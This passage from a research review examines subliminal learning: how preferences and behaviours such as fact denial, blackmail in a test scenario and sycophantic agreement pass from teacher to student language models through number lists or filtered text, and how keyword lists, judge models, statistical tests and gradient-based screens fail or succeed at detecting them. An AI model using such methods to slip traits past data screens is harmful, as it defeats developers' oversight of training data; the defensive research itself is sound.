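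Within these limits, the ranking was stable. Tang and colleagues made 72 comparisons between two students trained on numbers from the same Pythia teacher, one student from the teacher's own base and the other from a different base. The student from the teacher's base had the stronger preference throughout training in 70 of them. In the remaining two, it led at first, but the student from the different base overtook it late in training.

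### Good teachers and good students

How much of a trait passes between two models can depend greatly on which is the teacher and which is the student. One rerun of Pythia with newer training software passed the dog preference strongly to the original but acquired little from it. Among the three OLMo models, the one pretrained on the C4 web collection was a comparatively strong teacher for the other two, and the one pretrained on the Dolma collection was a comparatively strong student of the other two.

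To study this more closely, Tang and colleagues used checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during pretraining. They took 13 checkpoints from the second half of Pythia's pretraining, made a teacher from each, and trained a student from every checkpoint on every teacher's numbers. A simple product described most of the resulting 169 combinations:

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s$$

Here $M_{ts}$ is the gain when teacher checkpoint $t$ trains student checkpoint $s$, $a_t$ is how well checkpoint $t$ passes on the preference, and $b_s$ is how readily checkpoint $s$ acquires it. Across thirteen such grids, the product $a_t b_s$ accounted for 85–97% of the variation. Adding a term for how close the two checkpoints were in pretraining raised this to 95–98%. The extended formula also worked well for three of four OLMo models.

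Suppose, for example, that an early checkpoint has a teacher factor of 0.6 and a student factor of 0.2, while a late one has factors of 0.8 and 0.9. A teacher made from the early checkpoint then raises the preference by only 0.12 in a student made from the same checkpoint, but by 0.54 in a student made from the late one. A late teacher raises the early student's preference by 0.16. The team found a real case at step 85,000 of Pythia's pretraining, where numbers generated by the teachers had a larger effect on later checkpoints than on the checkpoint the teachers were made from.

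Weak transfer to a copy of the teacher's own base does not show that the same data are harmless to another model. The data may carry a signal that this base learns poorly.

These checkpoints are closely related, so the product formula may describe unrelated models less well. Early in Pythia's pretraining, teachers could already learn a near-perfect preference for an animal, but their numbers had little effect even on students from the same checkpoint. Transfer rose sharply only later, so pretraining apparently builds something that links traits to numbers and that transfer needs. The late rise, along with the transfer between separately trained models, suggests that some of the relevant structures arise independently in different networks, a possibility Hadley and Gultepe had raised.

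### How much of the signal is in the number frequencies

A teacher's preference might change how often it writes each number, or which numbers tend to follow which. To separate these possibilities, Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then took lists from the untuned model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, so the new numbers had no connection with the prompt or with one another.

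The artificial lists kept 40–92% of the transfer from the real ones across three versions of Pythia and four animals, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. Transfer depended on the specific numbers. When the team randomly reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons.

The Pythia figures make the artificial lists look slightly more effective than they are. The Pythia teachers had learned to stop early, so their real lists averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers, compared with about ten in the artificial lists. With a single random number per list, the share kept for the dog preference fell from 62% to 29%. Earlier teams also reached a different conclusion with larger chat models, finding that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its lists removed most of the transfer.

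The test used teachers and students from the same base model, so it does not establish that number frequencies carry traits between different models. They plausibly could, because a bias toward certain numbers is present in the data whichever model is trained on it, and two models could respond to that bias similarly if their pretraining gave those numbers similar associations.

### A larger test between Qwen and Llama

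Weak transfer between different models also appears in ordinary small chat models. Feng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one million number lists under a cat-loving prompt, then trained a Qwen student and a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student on them. After training, the Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Under the same settings, the Qwen student named it in 57–80%.

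Each setting had only one run, although two runs per student on 200,000 lists showed the same gap. The comparison is also with untrained Llama, so number training alone might make Llama more likely to mention cats. A control student trained on a million lists from an unprompted Qwen would help to rule this out.

If the result holds, it may explain some earlier failures. When Liu and colleagues exchanged data between Qwen, Llama and Gemma, for instance, they trained each student on 10,000 lists, a hundredth of the number in this experiment. An effect that reaches only a few percent after a million lists could easily be too small to detect after 10,000. Feng and colleagues also note that Simon Schrodi's team found some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen.

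Preferences have also passed between model families through filtered answers to ordinary questions. But later researchers attribute this to faint traces of the preference that a careful reader can often find in the answers, and Feng and colleagues agree.

### Soft labels and the teacher's hidden probabilities

With soft labels, a shared starting point may not increase transfer at all. In other experiments, Tang and colleagues had each student continue passages from web pages, encyclopedia articles and similar text, then train on the teacher's soft labels for those continuations. The teacher had acquired its preference from about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how much people love bears. The team excluded any student text that mentioned an animal, and trained control students with teachers whose documents named no animals.

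Among ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student came to prefer the teacher's animal more than its control did, and students from the teacher's own base had no consistent advantage. The preference also transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, which included Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, an OLMo model, and two generations of Qwen. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student's preference increased more with a teacher made from the other model than with one made from the student's own base. In all four failures, the teacher had at least a billion weights and the student was the smallest Pythia.

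These results are weaker evidence against the first premise than they seem, because the training signal was related to bears. No sentence mentioned a bear, but the teacher's probabilities at each position included one for the word "bear", and the fine-tuning had raised it.

Tang and colleagues tested how much transfer depended on animal names in a version of the experiment where the student matched only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they removed 43 spellings of common animal names from the comparison, transfer within Pythia-160M dropped sharply but did not disappear. Transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared, so it had depended mainly on the names themselves. A filter that checks only the text would miss these names, but they are visible in the teacher's probabilities. The transfer that remained within Pythia-160M is more likely to come from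 a signal that needs shared weights, although words related to animals may have remained in the comparison.

### Traits carried by the output vocabulary

Removing the trait's own name is not always enough. Madl describes how related words can carry a trait between models with different weights. The last layer of a language model has a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. The model's score for token $i$ is

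$$\text{score}_i = W_i \cdot h$$

where $W_i$ is the token's row and $h$ is the model's internal state at that position. A higher score gives the token a higher probability. With tens of thousands of rows and far fewer numbers in each, many rows have to point in similar directions, and related words tend to have similar rows.

Suppose the row for "eight" is (0.8, 0.6) and the row for "seven" is (0.6, 0.8). A student that learns to output "eight" more often might shift its internal state by (0.8, 0.6). That raises the score for "eight" by 1 and the score for "seven" by 0.96, even if "seven" never appears in its training data.

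Madl fine-tuned a Pythia-410M teacher to favour a single word, such as "seven" or "owl". The student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities after strings of random tokens, with the favoured word left out of the comparison. On neutral prompts, the student's probability for that word still rose from about 0.007% to about 50%. In a test on one such trait, also leaving out the 100 tokens whose rows were most similar to the favoured word's cut this probability from 49% to 3%. Leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency instead made no difference.

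Transfer did not require the student to start from the teacher's weights. Madl made another student from Pythia-410M-deduped, a separately trained sibling, and compared the two students in eight conditions that varied the strength of the teacher and whether the favoured word was masked. The sibling gained at least as much in all eight, even though its coverage was only about a quarter as high. A student made from RedPajama-INCITE-3B, a larger model from a different developer with the same tokenizer, averaged 58% over twelve masked words, compared with 53% for a student made from the teacher's own base.

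This works because separately trained models arrange their vocabularies in similar ways. For each word, Madl listed the 40 tokens with the most similar rows in Pythia-410M, then did the same for its sibling. The average overlap between the two lists (tokens on both divided by tokens on either) was 0.66, which corresponds to about 32 of the 40 tokens. Random sets of tokens had almost no overlap.

Training data can still be related to the trait after a word is masked. The token strings were random, but the student's targets included the teacher's raised probabilities for words such as "eight" and "eagle", and a person who saw them could probably guess the trait.

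Madl also ran an experiment closer to the original one. A teacher with a favourite digit wrote number lists, and the student trained on them with that digit masked. The probability of the digit rose from 0.015% to 1.7%, which is a large relative increase but a small absolute one. A favourite digit is also related to the content of number lists. Madl does not argue that preferences are transmitted mainly through similar vocabulary rows in ordinary subliminal learning.

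### Weight-dependent and widely shared carriers

Madl calls the part of a model that a trait needs in order to transfer its "carrier". Removing the carrier stops the transfer but leaves the student's openly taught behaviour in place. Some carriers depend on one set of weights. For example, Qwen's cat vector has accidental effects on which numbers Qwen chooses, and OLMo's cat vector does not have the same effects. Other carriers, such as the similarity between "seven" and "eight", are widely shared because separately trained models develop them independently. Giving the student a different base model should block a weight-dependent carrier but leave a widely shared one working.

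In the digit networks, transfer clearly depended on the starting weights. When Madl started students from different random weights than their teacher's, the students classified digits no better than chance. This fits the results of Brockers and colleagues, since these students did not share the teacher's output layers.

Within a single language model, the carrier can differ from trait to trait. Madl fine-tuned teachers to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities with words of agreement and correction masked. The students acquired 63% of the teachers' effect. Masking similar words as well reduced this only to 59%, whereas a comparable step had nearly eliminated transfer of a favourite word.

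Madl then combined parts of the trained student with parts of the original model. The habit remained when the student's inner layers fed the original output layer, but not when the original inner layers fed the student's output layer. The habit therefore lay mainly in the inner layers, which are more likely than the vocabulary to differ between models. That alone does not prove that the habit needs a shared starting point to transfer. Testing this directly would mean trying to pass the habit between models with different bases.

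The number-list results fit neither kind of carrier by itself. Pythia's numbers made OLMo prefer dogs, which should not have happened if the links between animals and numbers were purely accidents of one set of weights. But students from the teacher's own base had an advantage too large to expect if separately trained models fully shared those links. Both kinds of carrier may be at work, or separately trained models may develop the same links only in part. The experiments so far cannot distinguish between these explanations.

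### Why a different base does not make data safe

A modest number of hard-label lists from a model with a different base would usually be safe to train on. Transfer between models with different bases was weak or absent in most experiments with such lists, and also in the letter-counting test by Dubiński and colleagues.

A shared start greatly strengthens hard-label transfer but is not necessary for it, so it is unsafe to rule out transfer because two models started differently. An auditor who did so would have been wrong in all eight of Madl's comparisons. Those involved soft labels, which a developer can recognise in advance, but the weaker transfer from Qwen to Llama came through hard-label numbers alone. An effect of a few percent hardly matters if the trait is naming the cat, but it could matter a great deal if the trait is a harmful behaviour in a widely used model.

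To apply the rule, a developer also has to know which models are related. People who scrape text from the web often do not know which model wrote it, and even published descriptions of a model's origins can be wrong, as with the mislabelled versions of Pythia.

A developer still has reason to use the student in a screen even when it and the teacher have different bases, because the data's effect depends on how readily that student acquires the trait. In the Pythia experiments, the same number lists had very different effects on different students, including checkpoints from a single pretraining run.

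## What a generic classifier or a different judge model can see

According to the third premise, a classifier or language model without the shared weights cannot detect the signal. That would rule out the simplest screen, which is to have one classifier or language model read the data for every student. Such a screen takes little compute. Whether the premise is correct depends on what information the classifier or model has.

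| Reader | Information available | What it could detect in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list or content classifier | The text and a definition of unwanted content | Words and topics that someone named in advance |
| A different model as judge | The text, an instruction and general knowledge | Loose associations, such as 9 with a cat's nine lives |
| The student as judge | The same, but with the student's own weights | The same, plus any links peculiar to the student that it can put into words |
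| Statistical test | The suspect data and comparable clean data | Any difference in how often tokens or combinations occur, meaningful or not |

### Keyword lists and content classifiers

Madl tested a keyword filter with a public blocklist of 403 profanities and other unwanted terms, 55 of which are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. The student learned to match a teacher's probabilities with those 55 tokens left out of the comparison. Madl used five of the listed words as the teacher's trait, and training made each one 1,000 to 100,000 times more likely in the student.

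The preference for each word passed through the word's neighbours in the output vocabulary, as "seven" had passed through "eight". The blocklist covered one to five of the 40 tokens closest to each word. When Madl edited the output layer so that a word's row no longer overlapped with its neighbours' rows, the preference almost disappeared. A random edit of the same size left 8–63% of the preference.

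Madl chose words whose neighbours were mostly missing from the list, so other words might have transferred less. A very rare word can also become a thousand times more likely and still be rare. But a similar test with ten brand names produced a large absolute effect. With the brand's name masked, the student's probability for it rose to 40% on average. In free text, students named the brand in response to all 28 neutral prompts, while the untrained model never did.

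These failures do little to support the third premise. Separately trained models place similar words close together, so a developer could have used another model's vocabulary to extend the list. But even a long list would miss some traits. When the trait was agreeing with users' claims, Madl masked up to a thousand of the most revealing tokens and their neighbours, and the student still learned to agree.

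A content classifier screens for a topic instead of particular words. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) used one on data from Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors. Qwen answered 20,000 general prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged only four of the answers as touching on those subjects. Conmy removed those four and trained Llama-3.2-3B on the rest. Llama then denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test, compared with about 1% without this training. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content could be responsible, so the classifier may have screened for too narrow a topic.

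Even when a screen finds a relevant topic, removing it may not help. In another of Conmy's experiments, training a Nemotron model on answers from Gemma 4 raised its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from about 5% to 26%. Deleting all 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, so the remaining data were enough to transfer the behaviour. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemma's answers to them with another model's reduced the rate to 8.7%.

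### A different model as judge

A judge model can use associations that nobody listed. But in work by Blank and colleagues, student models trained on number lists that Haiku had passed still developed a strong preference for cats.

Haiku assessed each list separately for clues that depend on meaning. Suppose the trait makes a teacher write the number 61 more often, raising its count across 10,000 lists from 100 to 120. No judge, however capable, could detect this from a single list. A judge given the student's weights would still need many lists and the normal frequency of 61 for comparison.

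The original study also used outside language models as judges. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe) reports that neither these judges nor the study's other methods of analysing the data could identify the trait from the teacher's outputs. The third premise predicts this, but judges can also miss signals that don't depend on a particular set of weights.

One example is what Andrew Draganov and colleagues call phantom transfer, in which a teacher model's preference passes to a model from another family through filtered answers to ordinary questions. Feng and colleagues explain that the teacher prefers something such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and that a judge model is given the target and instructed to flag even subtle signs of the preference. The judge still misses some faint traces in the answers.

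Feng and colleagues checked this for Catholicism. They listed words that suggest the religion without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found them in about one in 200 released answers. The original judge, GPT-5.1-mini, had passed all of these answers. Given the same instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash rejected about half of a sample of answers with the listed words, but only 2% of a sample without them.

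Filtering with the better judge also made the data less effective. Feng and colleagues generated new answers with the same teacher and filtered them with Gemini. When students were trained on these answers with a rank-1 adapter, they named Catholicism about half as often as before. The comparison used only one training run per condition, but it suggests that one judge's approval is weak evidence of what another judge might find.

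More filtering helped little in Conmy's study of negative emotion. The teacher was Gemma-3-27B, which tends to express despair when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. Its answers to 20,000 prompts became training data for the student, a Qwen base model. A judge scored the emotion in each example from 0 to 10, and Conmy removed the 1,011 examples that scored 1 or more. Combining several passes by the judge removed 1,988. The student's average score for negative emotion in the final test was 0.68 after the single pass and 0.63 after the combined filter. That difference is within the variation between runs, and both scores were higher than those of a student trained on answers from a Llama model.

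Gemma and Qwen come from different families, so the signal that the judge missed was probably not tied to one set of weights. Conmy suggests that judges may overlook loose associations, such as London with rain. Judges could also have failed on number lists because they were weak or saw only one list at a time, so that failure isn't strong evidence that the signal exists only relative to the student.

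### The student as its own judge

The original study tested whether the student could identify the trait from examples placed in its prompt instead of training on them. Hadley and Gultepe report that students with hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt could not name the trait, although they had exactly the weights that the third premise calls for. This suggests that a reader needs more than the right weights. However, the prompts contained less evidence than students usually get in training, where they see at least 10,000 lists, often several times over.

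A model answers a question about a list by running the text forward through its weights to produce likely words. Training adds a backward step, the factor $J^\top$ in the first-order formula, which converts a slight excess of some number into a weight change that also affects the model's liking for cats. The model can answer questions about the data without computing that change.

Student A in the earlier two-weight example uses both of its weights to produce every output, but there is no reason to expect that it could describe how changing them would affect the trait. Hadley and Gultepe also found no sign of the animal in the untrained model's average activations on the lists.

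A screen that uses the student model therefore has to measure how training on the data would change that model, not just prompt it to classify the data.

### Comparing suspect data with clean data

A statistical test poses a more serious challenge to the third premise. Students can learn the trait from the teacher's data only if the trait changes the probabilities of the teacher's outputs, because otherwise the data would be no different from a clean teacher's. A test that compares the two teachers' datasets might therefore find the difference without using any student.

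Training a student on a dataset is one way to test the data for a hidden trait. Students trained on data from a teacher that favours cats come to favour cats too, and control students do not, so the students' answers distinguish the two datasets. The best possible test of the data alone would compare the probability of the data under the teacher with the trait and under the same teacher without it. That test must do at least as well as training a student.

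Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured the difference directly. For a given prompt, the "carrier drift" that trait $z$ causes in a possible output $c$, such as a number, is

$$\text{drift}_z(c) = \log p_z(c) - \log p_0(c)$$

$p_z$ is the probability the teacher gives the output when its prompt includes the trait, and $p_0$ is the probability when the prompt doesn't. If the trait raises the probability of 61 from 0.10% to 0.12%, the drift is $\log 1.2$, or about 0.18. A developer who has only the data must estimate such differences from how often each output appears.

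van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, tried to detect the difference with a trained classifier. They had Qwen2.5-7B write number lists with and without a prompt to love pandas. Both sets favoured numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two kinds of list apart.

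The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.53, meaning it would score a randomly chosen panda list above a randomly chosen control list 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Van der Weijden and colleagues concluded that the two sets were not meaningfully separable, although students trained on the panda lists came to favour pandas.

That conclusion holds for single lists but may not for whole datasets. Suppose the classifier's scores for the two kinds of list follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.53 then means the averages differ by about 0.11 standard deviations. With 100 lists of each kind, the averages would typically differ by less than one standard error, which could easily happen by chance. With 10,000 of each, the difference would be about 7.5 standard errors. If the classifier really does perform slightly better than chance, a developer with that many clean lists could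 detect the difference.

Other tests might do better, but the right features to compare are hard to identify. In the Pythia experiments, counting how often each number appears might be enough, since number frequencies alone preserved much of the transfer. In larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so a test may also have to measure their order and combinations.

The third premise is therefore too strong. A classifier or judge model without access to the student's weights can in principle detect that a trait has changed the data, if it has enough clean data for comparison.

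### The need for clean data from the same teacher

The clean data must come from the same teacher without the trait, using the same prompts, sampling settings and filters. Otherwise the test may detect a difference in one of these instead of the trait. For example, a test comparing Qwen's lists with Llama's would probably tell them apart because different models wrote them, whether or not either model had a preference for cats.

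An experimenter who creates a trait with a prompt can get clean data by removing the prompt. A developer who buys data from a company with a closed model depends on the seller for clean data, and a dishonest seller could put the trait in that data too. If the trait arose by accident, the seller may not know what to remove.

Sometimes no version of the teacher without the trait exists. Conmy found that even the base model of Qwen3.5-9B showed much of the censorship. Comparing the chat model's data with the base model's would therefore miss part of the trait, and would also pick up every other change from chat training.

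### Why a detected difference does not predict the effect

Many differences in data are harmless. When Blank and colleagues steered teacher models with random vectors, the student models learned the vectors from the teachers' numbers, but what the students said did not recognisably change. A sensitive test could flag those numbers just as it flags numbers from a cat-loving teacher. It could also flag data from a teacher whose prompt only asked for a different writing style.

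The teacher's trait also doesn't reliably predict what a student will acquire. Zhao and Zhong studied preferences for colours, cities and animals in 30 experimental conditions, which varied the model, the type of data and the training method. Each condition had 30 teachers with different traits, and every student started from its teacher's base model. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a student whose teacher preferred emerald could gain more of a preference for green than for emerald. The trait that gained more was often similar to the teacher's, but in 170 cases only traits from other groups gained more.

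The output statistics still contained useful information. Zhao and Zhong compared the drifts of every pair of traits and found that more similar drifts went with more transfer from one trait to the other. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 across 12 settings with Qwen2.5. Computing these drifts required the teacher's probabilities with and without each trait, which a buyer of finished data would not have.

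Using the untrained student itself gave better predictions. The researchers took the change that a trait prompt makes in the teacher's activations, added it to the student's, and measured which traits became more likely. These measurements correlated more strongly with transfer in all 12 settings, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. The comparison favours a screen that uses the student, although this method also requires the teacher's prompt.

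Training can even move a student away from the teacher's trait. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen students trained on lists from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. For every trait tested, Ministral-8B students acquired almost nothing from Ministral teachers. If a test had found a difference in the Ministral lists, it would have been a false alarm for those students.

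Whether a trait transfers also depends on the training method. The original study found that a preference for kangaroos did not transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, but Feng and colleagues got it to transfer strongly through number lists, with a rank-1 adapter and a tuned learning rate. They also found that the same set of cat lists produced a strong preference under one training method and almost none under another. A test that uses only the data gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot predict both outcomes correctly.

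A test that finds no difference could be more useful. If the suspect data had exactly the same distribution as the clean data, the trait could not affect any student, whatever the student's weights or training method. A finite sample can never fully prove that the distributions match, since a student may pick up a pattern the test was not designed to find. The result would also not rule out traits that the clean teacher already had.

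## Screening with the student's own gradients and activations

Under the fourth premise, a screen must use the student's own gradients or activations, because the same number lists can affect one student and not another. Researchers have tried several such screens without changing the student's weights. The results vary widely. One screen was almost perfect in small networks but did no better than chance in a language model.

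### How to compute coverage

Madl's coverage compares the student's first training step with the change that gave the teacher its trait. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the teacher's original weights from its final weights to get its change, $D$.
2. Run the planned training data through the untrained student and average the gradients of the training loss. The opposite of this average, $d_0$, is the direction of the student's first step.
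3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two, without taking the step:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{d_0 \cdot D}{|d_0|\,|D|}$$

In the earlier example with two weights, student A's coverage is 0.89. With the second teacher, whose change was (0.3, −0.1), coverage is 0.45, even though A lost some of the trait.

The first step requires the teacher's weights, which a buyer of data from a closed model does not have. It also works only if those weights have changed. With a prompted teacher, $D$ is zero and coverage is undefined, so the step cannot be used for most of the number-list experiments.

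### Coverage in digit networks

Madl first tested coverage in the small digit-recognition networks, where students learn from images of random noise. Madl used 54 kinds of noise, which differed in properties such as overall brightness and the amount of fine detail. For each kind, Madl computed coverage, trained students, and measured their accuracy at recognising digits. The rank correlation between coverage and accuracy was 0.95, so ranking the kinds of noise by coverage gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

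Only the direction of the first step was informative. Its size was a poor guide, with a correlation of −0.36, and so was the student's success in matching the teacher's extra outputs, which Madl could measure only after training.

Madl also predicted the results for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. The predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. One of the five contained only fine detail. Madl had expected it to transfer little, because digits are mostly smooth shapes, but the prediction based on coverage was 81.5% accuracy. The students reached 82.5%, probably because recognising digits depends on edges and strokes, which are fine detail.

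The coverage for this noise was only 0.056. As in Kitkana and Arora's experiments, a tiny cosine was enough for transfer, so a developer can't judge a coverage score without comparing it to results from similar training runs.

To check that the relationship was causal, Madl mixed two kinds of noise in different proportions while keeping their overall strength fixed. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. Coverage also correctly predicted that students with different random starting weights would learn nothing about digits. The correlation was weaker, at 0.45, in a small transformer, the type of network that language models use.

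A screen also has to sort data into safe and unsafe. Madl counted a trait as transferred if accuracy exceeded 30%, which happened for 25 of the 54 kinds of noise. Coverage separated these from the other 29 with an AUROC (the same measure as the panda classifier's AUC) of 0.997, where guessing would give 0.5. If each kind of noise that transferred the trait is paired with each kind that didn't, coverage put all but about two of the 725 pairs in the right order.

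AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, but a developer has to choose a cutoff. At a cutoff where coverage flagged 20% of the harmless cases, it flagged all of the harmful ones.

### Coverage in language models

Madl then tested coverage on the masked-word experiments, in which a teacher favours one word and the student learns the teacher's probabilities for all the others. He used 50 words for each of two models, sampled by frequency and word form. A word counted as transferred if the student gave it a probability above 30% on neutral prompts.

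| | Pythia-1B | Small Qwen3.5 model |
|---|---|---|
| Words that transferred | 7 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| AUROC of coverage | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.32 to 0.68 |

At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless words, the screen missed 14 of the 20 transfers in Qwen (70%). Flagging 20% of all words at random would miss 80%, so the screen did little better than chance.

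Qwen uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to score them as outputs, while Pythia has a separate table for each. Madl suspects that this difference matters, but the models also differ in vocabulary and design.

Coverage correlated with transfer in Pythia, but it did not measure anything that caused transfer. When Madl gave the student a different base model, average coverage fell by 0.18 but transfer stayed about the same. The words whose coverage fell most did not transfer any less.

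Madl distinguishes three ways a screen can be valid. A predictive screen's scores correlate with transfer across traits in one model. A mechanistic screen measures something that transfer depends on, so changing the score changes the transfer. A deployable screen has a fixed cutoff that keeps missed transfers below a stated rate, even for an unknown trait and possibly in a different model.

| Setting | Predictive | Mechanistic | Deployable |
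|---|---|---|---|
| Digit networks | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| Masked words in Pythia-1B | Yes | No | No |
| Masked words in Qwen | No | No | No |
| Agreement with users' claims | Not established | Weak evidence at most | No |

The last row is for teachers that agree with users whether or not the users are right. Coverage for this trait was positive but varied little across different training data, from 0.04 to 0.09. Changing the data to raise coverage did not raise transfer.

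Masked words put coverage at a disadvantage, because separately trained models share the word similarities that carry the preference. Madl therefore made a language model learn a word preference through random extra outputs, as in the digit networks. In all 16 versions, students from the teacher's base gained more of the preference than students from a different base, and the correlation between coverage and the gain was 0.53. The effects were small, with average probabilities of 4.8% and 1.6%. The results suggest that coverage can work in a language model when transfer depends on the starting weights, but a developer would need to know in advance that it does.

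An alternative screen for masked words scored each word by how closely its row in the output vocabulary resembled its neighbours' rows. In six hand-picked pairs of words in Qwen, the word with the higher score always transferred more. On the 50 sampled words, however, the AUROC was only 0.41 in Qwen and 0.58 in Pythia. Madl had originally chosen words to cover a wide range of scores, which made the screen look better than it was.

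Coverage was better at identifying which of several known traits would transfer. Madl compared the student's first step with the weight changes of six teachers, each with a different trait. In all six cases, the teacher with the highest coverage had the trait that the student later acquired. Guessing would get all six right about once in 47,000 attempts. This comparison needs no cutoff, because every score comes from the same student. But it can identify only traits for which a teacher's weights are available.

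### Gradients and activations on number lists

Hadley and Gultepe tried a screen that uses a list of candidate steering vectors instead of the teacher's weights. They made each teacher by adding an animal's vector to the model's activations, then sampled 512 number lists from each teacher and 512 from the unmodified model. They ran all the lists through the untrained student and examined the results in two ways.

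They first compared the student's average activations on the teacher's lists and on the ordinary lists. The difference showed no relation to the animal's vector. They then computed the gradient of the student's error with respect to its activations and averaged it over the teacher's lists. In Gemma 2B, this average aligned with the vector for the teacher's preferred animal. The alignment was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

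The contrast fits the earlier derivation, which depends on the backward step of training. Blank and colleagues also found that gradients on data from steered teachers contain a small but consistent component along the vector. The component is so small that the gradient from a single list would probably be too noisy to use.

The method has two serious limitations. It found nothing when the teacher got its preference from a prompt, which is the usual design in number-list experiments. Hadley and Gultepe knew which animal vectors to look for, and someone without the right candidate would probably have missed the trait, because translating the gradients into words produced nothing related to animals. Another way to look for the trait is to add the average gradient to the activations. This moderately raised the preference for the right animal in Gemma but had no clear effect in Llama.

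### Recovering the teacher's prompt

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) did recover the trait from prompted teachers' number lists, without a list of candidate traits. Their method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that would make the untrained student likely to write the same lists.

If the teacher is the student's own base model with a prompt $s^*$, the average error of the student under any prompt $s$ is

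$$\text{error}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathrm{KL}(p_{s^*}\,\|\,p_s)$$

The last term measures how far the student's probabilities under prompt $s$ are from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero when the probabilities match, so no prompt can fit the data better than the teacher's own. The result assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but it suggests that a prompt that fits real data well should resemble the teacher's.

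There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE starts with 128 artificial tokens, which are adjustable sets of numbers used in place of the system prompt. Training changes these numbers to fit the lists, while the student's weights stay frozen. Hu and colleagues then ask the student to state its system prompt. Because its answers are unreliable, they build a written prompt one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict a sample of 256 lists.

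The researchers tested this on lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One prompt for the cat lists described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". As system prompts, the recovered prompts made the model name the target animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 98% for the original prompts.

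Results from other methods are relevant to the fourth premise. In one method, GPT-5.4-mini read examples of the lists, proposed prompts, and received the student's error as a measure of how well each prompt fitted the data. It could not use the student's gradients, and it never named the animal in 20 runs. Several methods that did use gradients to search for actual words also failed, mostly producing gibberish. Gradients helped only when combined with the student's ability to put the artificial tokens into words.

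SALVE identifies the trait in the data, but this does not show whether the student will acquire it. In tests on four models, it recovered the teacher's preference about as well when the student's behaviour barely changed after training as when it changed a lot. Both Llama models hardly acquired the preference under the usual training method, so a warning based on SALVE would have been a false alarm for those runs.

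The same warning could be correct for a different training run. When Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during training and testing, the Llama models did acquire the preference. Training only the table that converts tokens into activations had a similar effect. Blank and colleagues report a simpler case. Steering Qwen with a peacock vector made it prefer peacocks, but a student had not acquired that preference after two passes over the data and had after ten.

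SALVE also recovered traits when Hu's team mixed the number lists with unrelated data, and when they used steering vectors instead of prompts. But the recovered text can include invented details, such as a mention of carbohydrates in a prompt about flattering users. A single prompt may also describe only a dataset's strongest effect and omit a weaker, more dangerous one.

### Adding the data's average activations to the student

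In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict behaviour from activations alone. Their method runs each training example through the untrained student, records the activations at the last token, and averages them over the dataset. It then adds a multiple of this average to the student's activations at every layer while the student answers test questions. If the student starts naming pandas as its favourite animal, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect.

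They tested four preferences on Qwen3-14B. The table shows how often the model named each target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four, but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but the rate fell sharply. Training on ordinary data reduced the rate even further, to 0.8%, so the hidden preference probably didn't cause most of the fall. Averaging activations does not reproduce these general effects of training.

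The results also depend on how much of the average is added. Wang and colleagues tried multiples from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who did not yet know the outcome would have to choose the multiple some other way. Too large a multiple makes the model produce nonsense. With 256 examples, the predicted rate for Reagan was 17.6% at a multiple of 2 but 10.0% at 3.

A related test on unsafe answers raises doubts about what the method measures. The training data were harmless instructions, some of which discussed safety. Adding twice the average activations raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 47.25%, but subtracting the same amount raised it to 48.0%. The rise therefore isn't good evidence that the data push the model in a particular direction. Disturbing the activations may simply make the model less safe, although random vectors reduced the rate. For instructions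 that did not mention safety, adding the average raised the rate but subtracting it did not.

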